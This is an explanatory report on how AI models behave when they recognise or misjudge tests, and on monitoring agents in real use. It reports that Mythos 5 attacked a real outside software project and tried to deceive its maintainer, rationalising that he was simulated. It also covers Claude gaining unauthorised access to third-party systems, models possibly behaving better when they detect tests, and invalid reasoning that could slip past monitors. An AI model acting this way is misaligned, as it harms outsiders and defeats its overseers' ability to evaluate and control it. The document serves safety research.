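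A language model that recognises a test can bias the result in either direction. If it thinks nothing is real, it may do things it wouldn't do to real people, so the test overstates the danger. If it suspects that its conduct is being tested, it may behave better than usual. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the rest. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%, while its rate in real use, where it sees no signs of a test, is 10%.

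The UK AI Security Institute tested whether two Anthropic language models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage safety research. Neither spontaneously tried to, but the institute couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they had detected that they were being tested.

### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, AISI tested another Anthropic language model, Mythos 5, on a security exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it attacked an outside software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment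 failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated, so it might have attacked because it wrongly believed they weren't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In long tasks, a language model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 then continued the task, with another language model simulating the results of its actions. Separately, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the situation.

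With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. With all 16 and an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, the additions should have reduced the attacks. The instruction had a much larger effect, which suggests that Mythos 5 could stop but that the facts alone weren't enough to make it do so. Järviniemi and colleagues call its behaviour a form of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments from language models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. All 15 were arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them most. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although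 many human programmers use such assistants.

This looks more like the result of a wrong goal than of recognising a test, since finishing the task seems to have outweighed the limits on how to do it. Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect that training favoured finishing tasks, but had no access to training details. The replays were simulations too, so Mythos 5 may have treated them differently from the original exercise.

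They then ran eight language models through 100 simulated security exercises in which an attack on an outsider might help. They counted how many runs reached the final stage of such an attack, and read the language models' written reasoning to see why the other runs stopped.

| Language model | Runs that reached the final stage | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
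| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult. It might attack more often if the attack were easier, so its score is weaker evidence of restraint.

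The low scores of the newer Anthropic language models are hard to interpret because these models may have recognised that they were being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it would behave as intended, in only 2% of runs, while the newer models mentioned this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or just better at recognising such tests. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, though the question itself may have prompted the idea.

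A better experiment would run the same exercises with and without signs that they are tests, much as Kutasov and colleagues changed only the AI's name. If a newer language model attacked more often without those signs, its good behaviour would depend partly on recognising that it was being tested.

### More varied simulations

Varied training works well at keeping a system from learning the wrong goal if the designers know what to vary, such as the coin's position in CoinRun. Useful variations are harder to guess for language models. Kutasov and colleagues added tools and more varied instructions to some of Claude's chat-based safety training. Although the tools were useless for the tasks, Claude's behaviour in the dilemmas improved slightly but significantly faster.

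Domain randomisation protects robots only against the kinds of variation that designers include in the simulation. Varied simulations can also share a flaw. If the same language model invents all the tool responses, a hundred different scenarios may contain the same signs that they are simulated. Testing an agent with unfamiliar simulated users has the same weakness if they are all more patient than real people.

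### More realistic simulations

Making simulations more realistic removes some of these signs, but newer language models may find others. In 89% of its runs on the 100 exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and each of the other models in less than 10%. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the July attack.

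A language model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to third parties' systems during security tests. Its instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. As simulations improve, a language model can infer less from a realistic setting about whether its actions affect anyone.

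A language model would be safer if it stayed within the limits of a task whether or not it identified the setting as real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the language model has correctly identified the simulation. They note that some language models also describe real use as a simulation, so it isn't reassuring to explain misconduct by saying the model took the setting for a simulation.

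### Checks on real use

Watching a system in real use avoids the question of whether a test was realistic enough. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes how Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment before letting it work more widely as an agent inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, when staff were using it under monitoring. Long tasks on a network had been difficult to test in such a short time. The institute argues that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue.

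But monitoring has to find rare events in a huge number of records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three of the four cases of unauthorised access. The search missed a set of records containing the fourth case, which occurred in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, from which an automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

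An agent's invalid reasoning may also mislead a monitor. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, the monitor that Anthropic runs on stored records would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of Anthropic's own incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor that checks what an agent did to outside systems is harder to mislead than one that relies on the agent's explanation. Even then, monitoring a live system may detect harm only after it has happened.

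### Why real training data isn't enough

Training on real data would remove a simulator's errors, but the data would still come from the past. CoinRun had no sim-to-real gap, since the agent was trained and tested in the same game, with the same controls and a correct reward. It still failed because the coin had moved. Thompson's circuit evolved on a real chip and failed at temperatures it hadn't been exposed to during evolution.

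A rare situation may also be missing from the training data, just as a small trial of an update may include nobody the update would harm. Two policies that differ only in that situation would then earn the same reward in training.

Conditions also change, sometimes because of the system itself. Claude's early safety training suited a chat assistant, but people then began to use Claude as an agent with tools. A larger sample of real chats from the earlier period would have contained few examples of agentic work. Customers give an assistant harder tasks as they learn what it can do, and attackers look for requests that its training didn't cover.

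Frequent retraining, like Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer, can keep up with gradual changes. An agent may even be able to learn from new conditions without new rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then continued to learn in test levels without reward information. It learned to go for the coin, but only after experience in the test levels.
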